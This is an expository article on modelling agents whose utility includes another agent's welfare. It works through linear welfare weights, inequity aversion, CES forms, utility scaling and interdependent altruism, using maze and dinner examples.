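# Modelling agents that help or harm each other: utility functions that include another agent's welfare

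## What it means for one agent's utility to include another's welfare

Economists, biologists and AI researchers often model an agent that helps or harms another by including the other agent's welfare, with a weight, in the utility function that the first agent tries to maximise. If the weight is positive, the agent will go to some trouble to help the other, and if it is negative, the agent will go to some trouble to hinder it. An agent with a weight of zero is indifferent to the other's welfare.

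In a maze, a small agent wants to reach a flower but cannot move a boulder. A large agent can push the boulder out of the small one's way, push it into the way, or leave it alone. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) showed 20 adults short animations of this sort and asked what each agent's goal was. In one, Large clears the boulder from Small's shortest route and then pushes Small onto the flower. In another, Large steps into Small's path and stays there. In the model behind the animations, the only part of a helping or hindering Large agent's utility that concerns itself is a penalty for moving, so its interest in Small has to come from another part.

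### The basic model

Payoff means what an agent gets for itself from an outcome, before any concern for others comes in: money, points, reaching a goal, less whatever effort it took. If the flower is worth 7 to Small and the walk costs 1, Small's payoff is 6. Utility means the number the agent acts to maximise. CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, part of an economics textbook, defines it by choice: between two feasible outcomes, the agent picks the one with the higher utility. For a purely selfish agent payoff and utility are the same number. For an agent with some concern for one other agent, the simplest model is

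utility = own payoff + r × the other's payoff

The welfare weight, r, is the rate at which an agent will trade its own payoff for another's. An agent with r = 0.5 will give up as much as half a unit of its own payoff to get the other agent one more unit. Altruism is a positive r held for its own sake, spite is a negative one, and r = 0 is indifference. The strength of spite, s, is −r, so an agent with r = −0.5 has s = 0.5 and will give up as much as half a unit of its own payoff to reduce the other's by one unit.

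In an example with invented numbers for the maze, moving the boulder in either direction lowers Large's own payoff by 1. Small's payoff is 6 if the path is clear, 4 if it has to walk round the boulder, and 0 if Large shuts it out.

| Large's action | Large's payoff | Small's payoff | Large's utility at r = 1 | at r = 0.25 | at r = 0 | at r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the path | −1 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |
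| Leave the boulder | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Block the path | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Large clears the path only if r is above 0.5, and blocks it only if r is below −0.25. In between, it does nothing. So a Large agent that leaves the boulder alone might still care about Small or dislike it, but not enough to justify the effort of pushing. The two thresholds differ because, for the same effort, Small gains 2 if Large clears the path and loses 4 if Large blocks it.

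Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, uses the same formula and signs for any number of players, adding r times the payoff of every other player. He also writes it as (1 − r) × own payoff + r × a social payoff. The two versions are identical if the social payoff is everybody's total, including the agent's own payoff. If it is only the other agent's payoff, a weight of 0.5 means that the agent values both payoffs equally, which is r = 1 in the first version. Anyone comparing weights across papers therefore has to check which version each paper uses and what its social payoff includes.

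A linear utility function with a fixed weight r on the other's welfare cannot explain why someone would strictly prefer to split a sum of money rather than keep it all or give it all away. CORE Econ describes a student, Zoë, who wins £200, keeps £140 and gives £60 to her flatmate Yvonne. With r below 1, Zoë would keep everything, because each pound would add more to her utility if she kept it; with r above 1, she would give everything away. Her weight must therefore change with how much each of them already has. When each has £120, for example, she would give up £4 to get Yvonne another £10, which is a welfare weight of 0.4. Milchtaich grants that richer models may predict people's behaviour better in some experiments, and treats the linear model as a first approximation to many of them, good when concern for the other is weak. On that reading, r is the ratio between what one more unit for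 the other adds to utility and what one more unit for oneself adds.

A value of r is also meaningful only once the modeller has fixed the scale for the other agent's welfare. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) points out that two utility scales can rank the other person's options identically and still lead the altruist to different choices. In the maze, suppose Small's three outcomes score 6, 5.5 and 0 instead of 6, 4 and 0. Small's ranking is the same, but a Large agent with r = 1 now gets 5 from clearing the path and 5.5 from leaving it, so it does not clear the path.

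### Edgeworth's coefficient

The formula goes back to a footnote in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), in which the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth studied bargains between two parties, X and Y, who have no competitors to turn to. Self-interest alone doesn't determine which of many possible bargains they will reach. Edgeworth supposed that the parties have some sympathy with each other. X then maximises P + λΠ, where P is X's own utility, Π is Y's, and λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Y likewise maximises Π + μP. (P and Π serve as payoffs here, since they measure how each side fares before sympathy is included.) As λ and μ rise, the range of bargains on which the two might settle narrows towards the one with the largest total, P + Π.

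Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that Edgeworth needed sympathy to get from self-interested bargaining to a utilitarian settlement, and that later economists kept the tools but dropped the ethics. Dziewulski and Woźny date altruism's entry into formal economic analysis only to the 1970s. One of the works they list, by Collard in 1975, reconstructs Edgeworth's argument in modern notation.

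Edgeworth's range for the weight was narrower than the modern one because it excluded the negative weights needed to represent spite. An appendix to *Mathematical Psychics* places most people between "the frozen pole of egoism" and full utilitarianism. They count a neighbour's happiness as a fraction of their own, and the fraction shrinks with social distance, so a sister can have a larger weight than a stranger.

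### Terms from game theory

Zoë's problem has one decision-maker. In a game, what an agent gets depends on other agents' choices as well as its own. The maze becomes a game once Small can choose between waiting for Large to shift the boulder and taking the long way round, because each agent's best move then depends on the other's.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect.

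| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A best response is the choice that gives an agent the highest utility, given what the others do. For a selfish player, defecting is the best response whether the other player cooperates (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does.

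A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who alone switches to cooperation reduces its payoff from 1 to 0.

An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would do better by cooperating and getting 3 each. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so a Pareto optimal outcome can be unfair. Edgeworth expressed the same idea when he defined a settlement as a contract that the parties cannot vary by common consent, which Baccini translates into the modern term.

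A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. In CORE Econ's example, two farmers, Anil and Bala, can each use a toxic pesticide or a gentler method of pest control, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the players are selfish, only the order of the four payoffs matters, so the farmers face the same problem as the players above. Once r is included, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. The modeller then replaces each payoff in the table with a utility. At r = 0.5, the lone cooperator's payoff of 0 becomes a utility of 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The modeller uses these utilities to find best responses and equilibria, while the payoffs still record how each agent fares.

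The account so far assumes that agents always choose the action with the highest utility. Real agents sometimes don't, and models often allow for this with softmax choice, which makes better options more likely but not certain. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its utility), where β sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. Take the Large agent with r = 1, whose three utilities were 5, 4 and −1. At β = 1, it clears the path 73% of the time, leaves the boulder 27% of the time and blocks the path about once in 550 tries. At β = 2, the value Ullman and colleagues used, it clears the path 88% of the time. At β = 0, it picks at random. Some models use softmax only for what agents expect of each other. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, has each agent predict the other with a softmax rule but always take its own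 best action.

### Concern for its own sake, and concern for what it brings

Suppose Small gives Large 2 units after reaching the flower if Large cleared the path. A Large agent with r = 0 gets −1 + 2 = 1 from clearing the path and 0 from doing nothing, so it clears the path. A Large agent with r = 1 also clears the path, and would have done so without the transfer. Both push the boulder, so an observer can't tell from the push which value of r Large has.

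The selfish agent's concern for Small is instrumental, meaning that it helps only because helping serves its own payoff. The altruist's concern is terminal, meaning that it values Small's payoff for its own sake. If the repayment stops, the selfish agent stops moving the boulder, while the altruist continues. Harm can also be instrumental or terminal. A Large agent with r = 0 may block Small because it wants the flower for itself and Small is a competitor, whereas a spiteful Large agent will block Small even when it has no use for the flower.

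Favours that an agent expects in return for helping belong in its own payoff. A modeller who instead represents them with a positive weight r on the other agent's welfare may fit past behaviour perfectly but then predict help that never comes, and one who does both counts the same motive twice. Dziewulski and Woźny exclude strategic motives by modelling a "parent" whose choice affects a "descendant" who can do nothing in return. They set aside a separate literature in which purely self-interested people behave altruistically to sustain long-term cooperation.

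Concern for another's welfare can be terminal even if it has an evolutionary explanation. In biology, Hamilton's rule holds that natural selection favours acts that maximise an individual's own fitness plus r times that of each relative affected, where r is their relatedness (0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings). Milchtaich notes that this has the same form as the linear model, and that relatedness can be negative in small populations, which makes spite possible. The rule explains how a tendency to help could have spread, but it does not imply that an animal helping its sister is working out the benefit to its genes.

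The value of r also doesn't measure how much good an agent does. Wu and colleagues give the example of a child who means to help with the shopping but only slows the parent down. They also model an agent that hinders while wanting to look helpful, using two numbers. One is a constant that plays the same role as r, positive for helping and negative for hindering. The other represents how the agent wants to appear. An agent with a negative r can therefore make a move that looks helpful.

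### The modeller's decisions, in order

Anyone who wants to use the model on a real case has to settle six things, and the earlier choices constrain the later ones.

1. What counts as the other's welfare. Large might care about Small's payoff, or only about whether Small gets to the flower, however tired it is on arrival. It might also care about Small's utility. If Small in turn cares about Large's, each utility becomes an input to the other and the modeller has to solve for both at once.

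2. Which form the concern takes. A fixed r is the simplest. Zoë's split of the prize already calls for something more flexible, and some people mind less about how much another gets than about who is ahead.

3. How to solve the model. For a lone decision-maker it is enough to compare utilities, as in the maze table. In a game the modeller can look for an equilibrium, or can cap how deeply the agents reason about each other. Ullman and colleagues stop after one step: Large thinks about Small's plans, but Small does not think about Large's motives.

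4. How to infer concern from behaviour. An observer sees the boulder move and wants to know why. Inverse planning works backwards, asking which goals would have made the observed actions sensible.

5. How to estimate its size. Knowing that r is positive does not tell us whether it is 0.1 or 0.9. Choices that put a price on helping, like Zoë's £4 for Yvonne's £10, narrow it down.

6. How to build it into an agent. A designer who adds one agent's reward to another's is choosing r where the psychologist was measuring it. The designer has to pick the number, and also decide whose reward the agent should count and how the agent is to know what that reward is.

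## Choosing what the agent cares about and in what form

In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let people donate to a smoker with diabetes who would pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the shop price. Given the price of the patches in cash, the patient would buy something else. Average donations were 40% higher among people who could give only patches than among people who could give only money. When people could give both, more than 90% of the donations were patches. Three further experiments, one of which replaced the money with food stamps, confirmed the results.

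Suppose the patches cost £30 and the patient values them at £10 (all numbers here are invented). Donor A's concern is non-paternalistic, meaning that A measures the patient's welfare by the patient's own preferences, so £30 in cash counts for 30 and the patches count for 10. Donor B's concern is paternalistic, meaning that B judges what the patient consumes by B's own standard, in this case health. B scores the patches at 20 and the cash at 0. If each has set aside £30 to give, A sends cash and B sends patches, even if both have r = 0.5.

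Dziewulski and Woźny define a paternalist as someone whose ranking of the options stays the same whatever the other person's preferences are. This suggests testing for paternalism by changing what the recipient wants and seeing whether the helper's choice changes. They also call one helper more altruistic than another if the recipient would always prefer the first one's choices, whatever the recipient's preferences are. By that standard, A is more altruistic than B. Someone who thinks addiction distorts the patient's preferences may not accept the standard, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that recipients are wrong about their own good.

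Most experimental economists avoid the issue by using material payoff. In their review of the field, *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) define a social preference as one in which another player's material payoff enters the utility function. Experimenters set these payoffs themselves, so they know exactly what each person gets. When only money is at stake and more is always better, caring about what people get seldom differs from caring about what they want.

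When rewards arrive at different times, the modeller must also choose whether Large counts Small's present reward or its expected future reward. In the maze, Small gets its reward on reaching the flower, not when the boulder is cleared. A Large agent that counts only Small's present reward will therefore never push the boulder, however high its r. If it counts expected future reward, it may push, but the modeller must decide whose expectations to use. Small may be heading left because it believes the flower is there, while Large has seen that it is on the right. The modeller must also decide whose discount rate to use. Suppose Small can have 6 today or 10 tomorrow. If Small discounts tomorrow's rewards by half, it prefers the 6. A Large agent that discounts them by only a tenth values the options at 6 and 9, so it steers Small towards waiting.

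In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) had some subjects decide which payments, at which dates, other subjects could choose from. They often removed the impatient options, believing that this helped the choosers, even though they could have given advice instead. They did so even when every payment was delayed, so the usual defence, that immediate money is a temptation, can't fully explain their behaviour. They acted as if to bring other people's choices into line with their own aspirations, not to remove options that they wished they could resist themselves. A helper can therefore sincerely believe that it is doing good without following the recipient's preferences. To predict donors like those in the patch experiment, the modeller should put the patient's health into the donor's utility function, regardless of the patient's own view of it.

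### The linear weight and its angle

Once the modeller has settled what welfare means, the simplest form is the fixed weight r from the maze table. Psychologists often express the same weight as an angle, called social value orientation. The agent maximises cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × the other's payoff. Dividing by cos θ changes no choices as long as cos θ is positive, and it leaves own payoff + tan θ × the other's payoff, so

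r = tan θ

An angle of 0° corresponds to r = 0, about 27° to r = 0.5, 45° to r = 1, and −45° to r = −1, which describes an agent that maximises its lead over the other. The angle can also describe agents that no finite r can. At 90° the agent cares only about the other's payoff, and beyond 90° it prefers a lower payoff for itself.

The angle psychologists report from experiments is usually not this θ. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a slider measure in which a person makes six choices, each from a line of possible splits between self and other. The experimenter averages the amounts allotted to self and to the other, subtracts 50 from each average, and takes the angle whose tangent is the other's result divided by the person's own. Someone who always gives the other as much as possible scores 61.39° rather than 90°, and a perfectly consistent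 competitor scores −16.26° rather than −45°.

Taking the tangent of a slider score as r is a mistake even for small weights. The slider's six lines join four points, (50, 100), (85, 85), (100, 50) and (85, 15), with the chooser's payoff first. An agent with a fixed r always chooses one end of a line, unless it is indifferent along the whole line. Every r between 0 and about 0.41 leads to the same choices and a score of 7.82°, and every r between about 0.43 and 1 leads to 37.09°. Murphy and colleagues describe 7.82°, the most common score in their sample, as perfectly individualistic, but a linear agent with r = 0.4 would also get it. People who stop partway along the lines do get scores in between, but then their weight isn't fixed.

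A fixed weight also poorly describes people who both help and harm others. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Fehr and Charness report that dictators typically give away about 20%, which suggests a positive r. In an ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed division, leaving both with nothing. Many people reject low offers, paying to reduce the proposer's payoff, which suggests a negative r. The angle has the same problem, since it is the same weight in another notation.

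### Inequity aversion: a weight that changes sign

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike being behind others and also dislike being ahead of them. For two players:

utility = own payoff − α × (the amount by which the agent is behind) − β × (the amount by which it is ahead)

Only one of the two amounts can be above zero at a time. When the agent is ahead, its utility is

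own − β × (own − other) = (1 − β) × own + β × other

Dividing by 1 − β, to put the agent's own payoff back at a weight of one, gives

r = β/(1 − β) when ahead

When the agent is behind, its utility is

own − α × (other − own) = (1 + α) × own − α × other

and dividing by 1 + α gives

r = −α/(1 + α) when behind

So inequity aversion is a welfare weight, r, that is positive when the agent is ahead and negative when it is behind. When the agent is ahead and β = 0.5, r is 1, and the agent is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. When the agent is behind and α = 4, r is −0.8, and the agent will give up a dollar to take $1.25 from the other person. However large α gets, r never falls below −1, because giving up a dollar to take a dollar from the other person leaves the gap unchanged.

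Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. An agent with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead, which they find implausible. They believe that some people have a negative β, meaning they enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games studied. Assuming that α is at least β does not guarantee that the weight r is larger in magnitude when the agent is behind. With α = β = 0.5, r is 1 when the agent is ahead and −0.33 when it is behind, so it will pay more to help someone poorer than to hurt someone richer by the same amount.

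The ratio r gives the trade-off on each side of equality, but because the divisors 1 − β and 1 + α differ, it cannot be used to compare an outcome in which the agent is ahead with one in which it is behind. That comparison requires the original formula. Fehr and Charness use α differently, as the weight on the other's payoff, so their α is negative where Fehr and Schmidt's is positive.

With more than two players, Fehr and Schmidt have the agent compare itself with each of the others and average the results. In Bolton and Ockenfels's alternative (2000), the agent cares about its own payoff and its share of the total. Suppose an agent has 4 and the other two players have either 4 each or 8 and 0. The agent's share is a third in both cases, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's model it is indifferent between them. In Fehr and Schmidt's, its utility is 4 in the first case and 4 − 2α − 2β in the second.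 But neither model includes a dislike of inequality between other people as such.

Both models take equality as the fair outcome. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where subjects are strangers and get their roles at random. When one person has done more of the work, equality is a less reasonable standard, and the modeller needs a different reference point.

### Two weights, without assuming their signs

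Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), use a more general form, with one weight for each side of equality:

utility = (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other, when ahead

utility = (1 − σ) × own + σ × other, when behind

In terms of r, the weights are ρ/(1 − ρ) and σ/(1 − σ). Fehr and Schmidt's model is the case where ρ = β and σ = −α. If ρ and σ are both negative, with σ no higher than ρ, the agent is competitive. If both are positive, with ρ larger, the agent has what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences, which means it wants everyone to have more and cares most about whoever has least.

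That last case follows from a simple motive. Let the agent put a weight k on a measure of social welfare, and let that measure be m × the lower of the two payoffs + (1 − m) × their total:

utility = (1 − k) × own + k × [m × lower payoff + (1 − m) × total]

When the agent is behind, its own payoff is the lower one, and collecting terms gives a utility of own + k(1 − m) × other, so r = k(1 − m). When it is ahead, the other's payoff is the lower one, and the utility is (1 − km) × own + k × other, so r = k/(1 − km). With k = m = 0.5, r is 0.25 when behind and 0.67 when ahead. The agent values a richer person's payoff only because it adds to the total.

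Three agents, each dividing 10 units, show how the forms differ. The first has a fixed r of 0.5, the second is inequity averse with α = 1 and β = 0.6, and the third has social-welfare preferences with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2. Each split lists the agent's own payoff first.

| Split | Fixed weight, r = 0.5 | Fehr–Schmidt | Charness–Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 | 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 |
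| (5, 5) | 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 8) | 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 | 2 − 1 × 6 = −4 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 |

The first agent likes (8, 2) best and, as with Zoë, no fixed weight would make it strictly prefer the equal split. The other two agents prefer the equal split and give the same scores to the first two rows, so we can't distinguish them with a dictator game in which they never end up behind, but we can with an ultimatum game. Rejecting the offer gives both players nothing, which both agents score as 0, so the inequity-averse agent rejects (2, 8) and the social-welfare agent accepts it.

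Real people do reject such offers, which is a problem for social-welfare preferences. To account for this, Charness and Rabin add a third parameter that lowers both weights when the other player has behaved badly. This parameter belongs with the models of intentions and kindness discussed later. They object to inequity aversion because, in the ultimatum game, a wish to retaliate and a wish to reduce inequality both lead a player to reject an unequal offer.

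Charness and Rabin's experiments, with 467 participants and 29 games, distinguished a dislike of unequal payoffs from a concern for the other player's welfare. In one game, 26 people chose between 400 for each player and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other, and 69% chose the second. As Fehr and Charness point out, this choice costs the chooser nothing, so it is evidence against a dislike of being behind but is compatible with plain selfishness. In another game, 48 people could give up 25 of their 400 to raise the other player from 400 to 750, and 48% did. Their choice implies that they put a weight r of at least 25/350, or 0.07, on the other player's payoff when they were behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't allow that weight to be positive.

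Charness and Rabin then fitted several forms to 903 decisions. A single weight was estimated at 0.212, which is r = 0.27. With separate weights, ρ was about 0.42, or r = 0.73, and σ was indistinguishable from zero. The single weight was therefore an average of two quite different attitudes and didn't describe either well. Letting ρ vary separately also improved the fit a great deal, while letting σ vary separately hardly improved it. This is good evidence for letting the weight depend on who is ahead, but weaker evidence that people in general don't mind being behind. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that the estimates depend on their choice of games, and their subjects were students. Fehr and Charness find that inequality aversion is much more common in broader population samples.

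### Curved forms

All the forms so far are straight lines, with at most one kink where payoffs are equal. An agent dividing a fixed sum will therefore keep everything, split it equally or give everything away, apart from ties. Zoë, who gave away £60 of her £200, did none of these. A form with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, can account for her:

utility = [(1 − a) × ownᵖ + a × otherᵖ]^(1/p)

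Here a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the other's payoff, and p, which is at most 1, sets how fast the agent's concern changes as payoffs become unequal. The welfare weight now depends on how much each of them already has:

r = a/(1 − a) × (own/other)^(1 − p)

At p = 1, r is the same whatever the ratio of payoffs. As p falls below 1, the agent cares more about the other when the other has less. As p approaches minus infinity, the agent cares only about the lower of the two payoffs.

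Two facts about Zoë determine her two parameters. When both women have £120, her r is 0.4. Because the payoffs are equal, a/(1 − a) = 0.4, so a is about 0.29. She also stopped giving when she had £140 and the other woman had £60. Each pound she gave cost her a pound, so her r at that point must have been 1. So 0.4 × (140/60)^(1 − p) = 1, which gives a p of about −0.08.

In this form r is never negative, so the function cannot represent spite or a dislike of being behind. Fehr and Charness, in *Online Appendix for Social Preferences*, describe an experiment in which subjects who were behind could reduce inequality only by cutting both players' payoffs. Eight of the 34 did so, and although the sample is small, no value of a or p fits their choices. CES also needs positive payoffs, so it cannot be used for the maze as it stands, where pushing the boulder leaves Large at −1.

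A modeller can instead add curvature to an inequity-averse function by raising the payoffs and the gaps to a power. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) does this in a seven-parameter function chosen from 526 candidates. Without curvature, adding a separate altruism term to α and β gains nothing in a two-person model. If the altruism term has weight v, the result is the same as Charness and Rabin's form with ρ = (v + β)/(1 + v) and σ = (v − α)/(1 + v). These two weights cover every combination of v, α and β, so no set of two-person choices could separate the three motives.

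### Putting two agents on one scale

If the weight r is 0.5 with both payoffs in pounds, it becomes 0.005 when the modeller records the other agent's payoff in pence, even though the first agent cares about the other as much as before. The correction is easy with money, but if welfare means the satisfaction of preferences, there is no established rate for converting one agent's units into the other's.

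Asking Small about gambles narrows down its utility scores but does not fix them completely. Suppose Small is indifferent between a certain walk round the boulder and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a clear path and a one-third chance of being shut out. If the clear path scores 6 and being shut out scores 0, the walk has to score 4, which rules out a score of 5.5. But scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 fit the gambles just as well as 6, 4 and 0. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) states the general rule that two utility functions represent the same preferences if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

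The multiplier changes what Large does. At r = 1, clearing the path adds 2 to Small's score on the first scale, which outweighs Large's effort of 1. On the second scale it adds only 0.5, so Large stays put. Raising r to 4 restores the original behaviour.

Adding a constant to the other agent's scores makes no difference to a linear agent, because it adds the same amount to every option, but it does matter in the other forms. If the constant is 10, an agent that was ahead by 8 to 2 is now behind by 8 to 12, so under inequity aversion its r changes from positive to negative. The linear form only requires that a unit means the same for both agents. Fehr and Schmidt's and Charness and Rabin's forms also require that the modeller can tell which agent is better off.

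To predict how a linear agent treats one other agent, the modeller can pick any scale, estimate r on it and keep to it, because the scale and r affect the agent's choices only through their product. However, the resulting r can't be compared with anyone else's, or with the same agent's r towards a third party.

Measuring welfare in money provides a common unit, and people's choices reveal how much they would pay. But a pound matters more to someone who has few of them. If a rich person would pay £100 to avoid a nuisance and a poor person would pay £10 to avoid a worse one, a money scale counts the rich person's nuisance as the greater harm.

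Another method gives each agent's best outcome a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. This needs no money and treats the agents alike, but it assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake, so a person choosing between two flavours of ice cream counts for as much as one choosing between health and illness. The scores also depend on which outcomes are on the list. Small's 6, 4 and 0 become 1, 0.67 and 0, and clearing the path is worth 0.33. Adding an accident that would score −6 to the list reduces the value of clearing the path to 0.17, even though nobody is going to cause the accident.

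Sourbut and colleagues subtract a constant from each utility function and then divide by a measure of how widely the scores spread. One version subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so all the outcomes affect the scale, not just the two extremes, but someone has to decide how much each outcome counts. Sourbut and colleagues argue against counting only the outcomes that might occur in equilibrium, because how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree. Their method discards the strength of each party's preferences, which is right for their aim of measuring whether a machine has the same preferences as the person it acts for. But a modeller who uses the method to set a welfare weight assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

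A modeller can avoid the question of how strongly each agent prefers an option by using only rankings, which choices can reveal. Dziewulski and Woźny do this with the Borda rule from voting theory. Each agent gives an option one point for every option that is no better than it, including itself, and the helper adds its own points to the other agent's. In the maze, Large ranks leaving the boulder first and the two ways of pushing it, clearing and blocking, equal last, giving them 3, 2 and 2 points respectively. Small gives 3 points to clearing, 2 to leaving and 1 to blocking. Clearing and leaving tie at 5 points.

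Suppose Large can also push the boulder halfway, at the same cost as clearing the path, and Small ranks this between clearing and leaving. Clearing gets 3 points from Large and 4 from Small, leaving gets 4 and 2, and the halfway push gets 3 and 3. Although Large doesn't choose the halfway push, adding it as an option breaks the tie between clearing and leaving, so Large clears the path.

All of these methods require a judgement about how much each agent's gains count, which data on each agent's own preferences can't determine. The modeller should state the scale next to every r.

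### Choosing between the forms

A linear weight on the other agent's welfare is a sensible starting point for a two-person model. The first thing to check is whether the agent treats people who have more than it does differently from people who have less. A form with a separate weight for each case needs data from both.

| Form | What it can express | What it cannot express | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
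| Fixed linear weight, r | Altruism, indifference or spite, as a single rate of exchange | Helping and harming by the same agent; a strict preference for sharing a fixed sum | Small stakes, weak concern, or a first model of a game |
| Social value orientation, r = tan θ | The same, plus caring only about the other | The same as the linear weight | Comparing agents on one bounded scale; not for reading r off a slider score |
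| Fehr–Schmidt, α and β | Generosity when ahead and envy when behind | Paying to help someone who is already ahead; enjoying being ahead | Bargaining between equals, where people may reject unequal offers |
| Charness–Rabin, ρ and σ | Competitive, inequity-averse and social-welfare preferences | Unequal splits of a fixed sum, except as ties; retaliation, unless the third parameter is included | Data with the agent both ahead and behind, when the signs are unknown |
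| CES, a and p | Concern that grows smoothly as the other has less; partial sharing | Spite, envy, and payoffs of zero or below in general | Dividing money or goods at varying prices |

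## When agents care about each other's utility

In all the forms compared above, one agent cares about another's payoff. Someone in love may care instead about their partner's overall happiness, which can depend on their own. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, borrow the example of a couple having dinner together. If she enjoys her meal, he is happier, which makes her happier, which makes him happier, and so on. Each person's utility depends on the other's, so the modeller has to solve for both at once.

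Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, argues that if one agent is glad because another is happy, the first agent's utility should depend on the other's utility. He makes an exception for firms, which probably care about each other's profits and not about any feelings the profits cause. Other modellers count only payoffs, which avoids the loop where each agent's utility depends on the other's. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper on learning agents, puts each agent's weight on the others' intrinsic rewards, which leave out whatever those agents feel about anyone else.

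### Solving for two agents

Call the couple Ann and Ben. Their payoffs from the meal are x1 and x2, Ann puts a weight a on Ben's utility, and Ben puts a weight b on hers:

u1 = x1 + a × u2

u2 = x2 + b × u1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u1 = x1 + a × x2 + ab × u1. Collecting the u1 terms on one side and dividing by 1 − ab gives

u1 = (x1 + a × x2)/(1 − ab)

and, by the same steps, u2 = (x2 + b × x1)/(1 − ab).

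Suppose the meal is worth 4 to Ann and 2 to Ben, and both weights are 0.5. Ann's utility is (4 + 1)/0.75 = 6.67 and Ben's is (2 + 2)/0.75 = 5.33. The two values are consistent, since 4 + 0.5 × 5.33 = 6.67 and 2 + 0.5 × 6.67 = 5.33.

Jamison reaches the same numbers by having each agent start with its own payoff and repeatedly revise its utility based on the other's current utility.

| Round | Ann | Ben |
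|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.13 |
| Limit | 6.67 | 5.33 |

He proves that with two agents the process settles down whenever both weights are between −1 and 1.

The loop changes Ann's utility but not her choices. Dividing by 1 − ab multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same positive number, here 4/3, so she ranks outcomes by x1 + 0.5 × x2, as if she had a welfare weight of r = 0.5 on Ben's payoff. So with two agents and linear utilities, nobody can tell from Ann's choices whether she cares about Ben's utility or his payoff, and Ben's feelings about her don't affect what she does. The multiplier matters only under softmax choice, where it has the same effect as raising β by a third.

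Simon and colleagues, like Jamison in his examples, use weights that add up to one. Ann's utility is then α1 × her payoff + (1 − α1) × Ben's utility, and Ben's has the same form with α2. Solving these equations gives Ann a weight on Ben's payoff of

r = (1 − α1) × α2/α1

If α1 is 0.5, r is 0.5 when Ben is equally altruistic and 1 when he is selfish. Jamison accordingly finds that in a prisoner's dilemma, it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish player than with another altruist. His explanation is that defection hurts an altruist less, because the altruist places some value on the defector's gain. But the effect depends on a convention under which people who care more about others care less about their own payoffs. It disappears if both players' own payoffs keep a weight of one, as in Ann's and Ben's original equations.

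Simon and colleagues discuss an older objection from Bell and Keeney, that the loop counts the same enjoyment twice. They reply that solving the equations directly avoids the endless sequence. That is enough for predicting choices, but adding up the solved utilities can still double-count enjoyment. Ann's and Ben's payoffs total 6, but their utilities total 12. If Ben cares about Ann with b = 0.5 but she doesn't care about him, total utility is 1.5 × x1 + x2, so a planner who maximised it would favour Ann because Ben cares about her.

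### More than two agents

For any number of agents, the modeller can put the weights in a matrix A, with a row for each agent showing its weight on everyone else's utility and a zero for itself. With the utilities in a list u and the payoffs in a list x,

u = x + A u, so u = (I − A)⁻¹ x

where I is the identity matrix. When updating converges, the inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *The pursuit of happiness*, read this series as concern spreading through a network. The matrix A holds each agent's concern for others, A² the concern that reaches someone through one intermediary, and so on. If Ann dislikes Ben and Ben dislikes Carl, each with a weight of −0.5, and there are no other feelings among them, Ann ends up with a weight of +0.25 on Carl's payoff, even if she has no opinion of him.

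Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asked when such a system gives each person a unique utility for every allocation. He showed that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers the well-behaved cases. The matrix I − A has ones down its diagonal, and the simplest version of the condition is that the absolute weights in each agent's row add up to less than one. More generally, it is enough to find a positive number h for each agent such that

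h of agent i > the sum, over the other agents j, of |i's weight on j| × h of agent j

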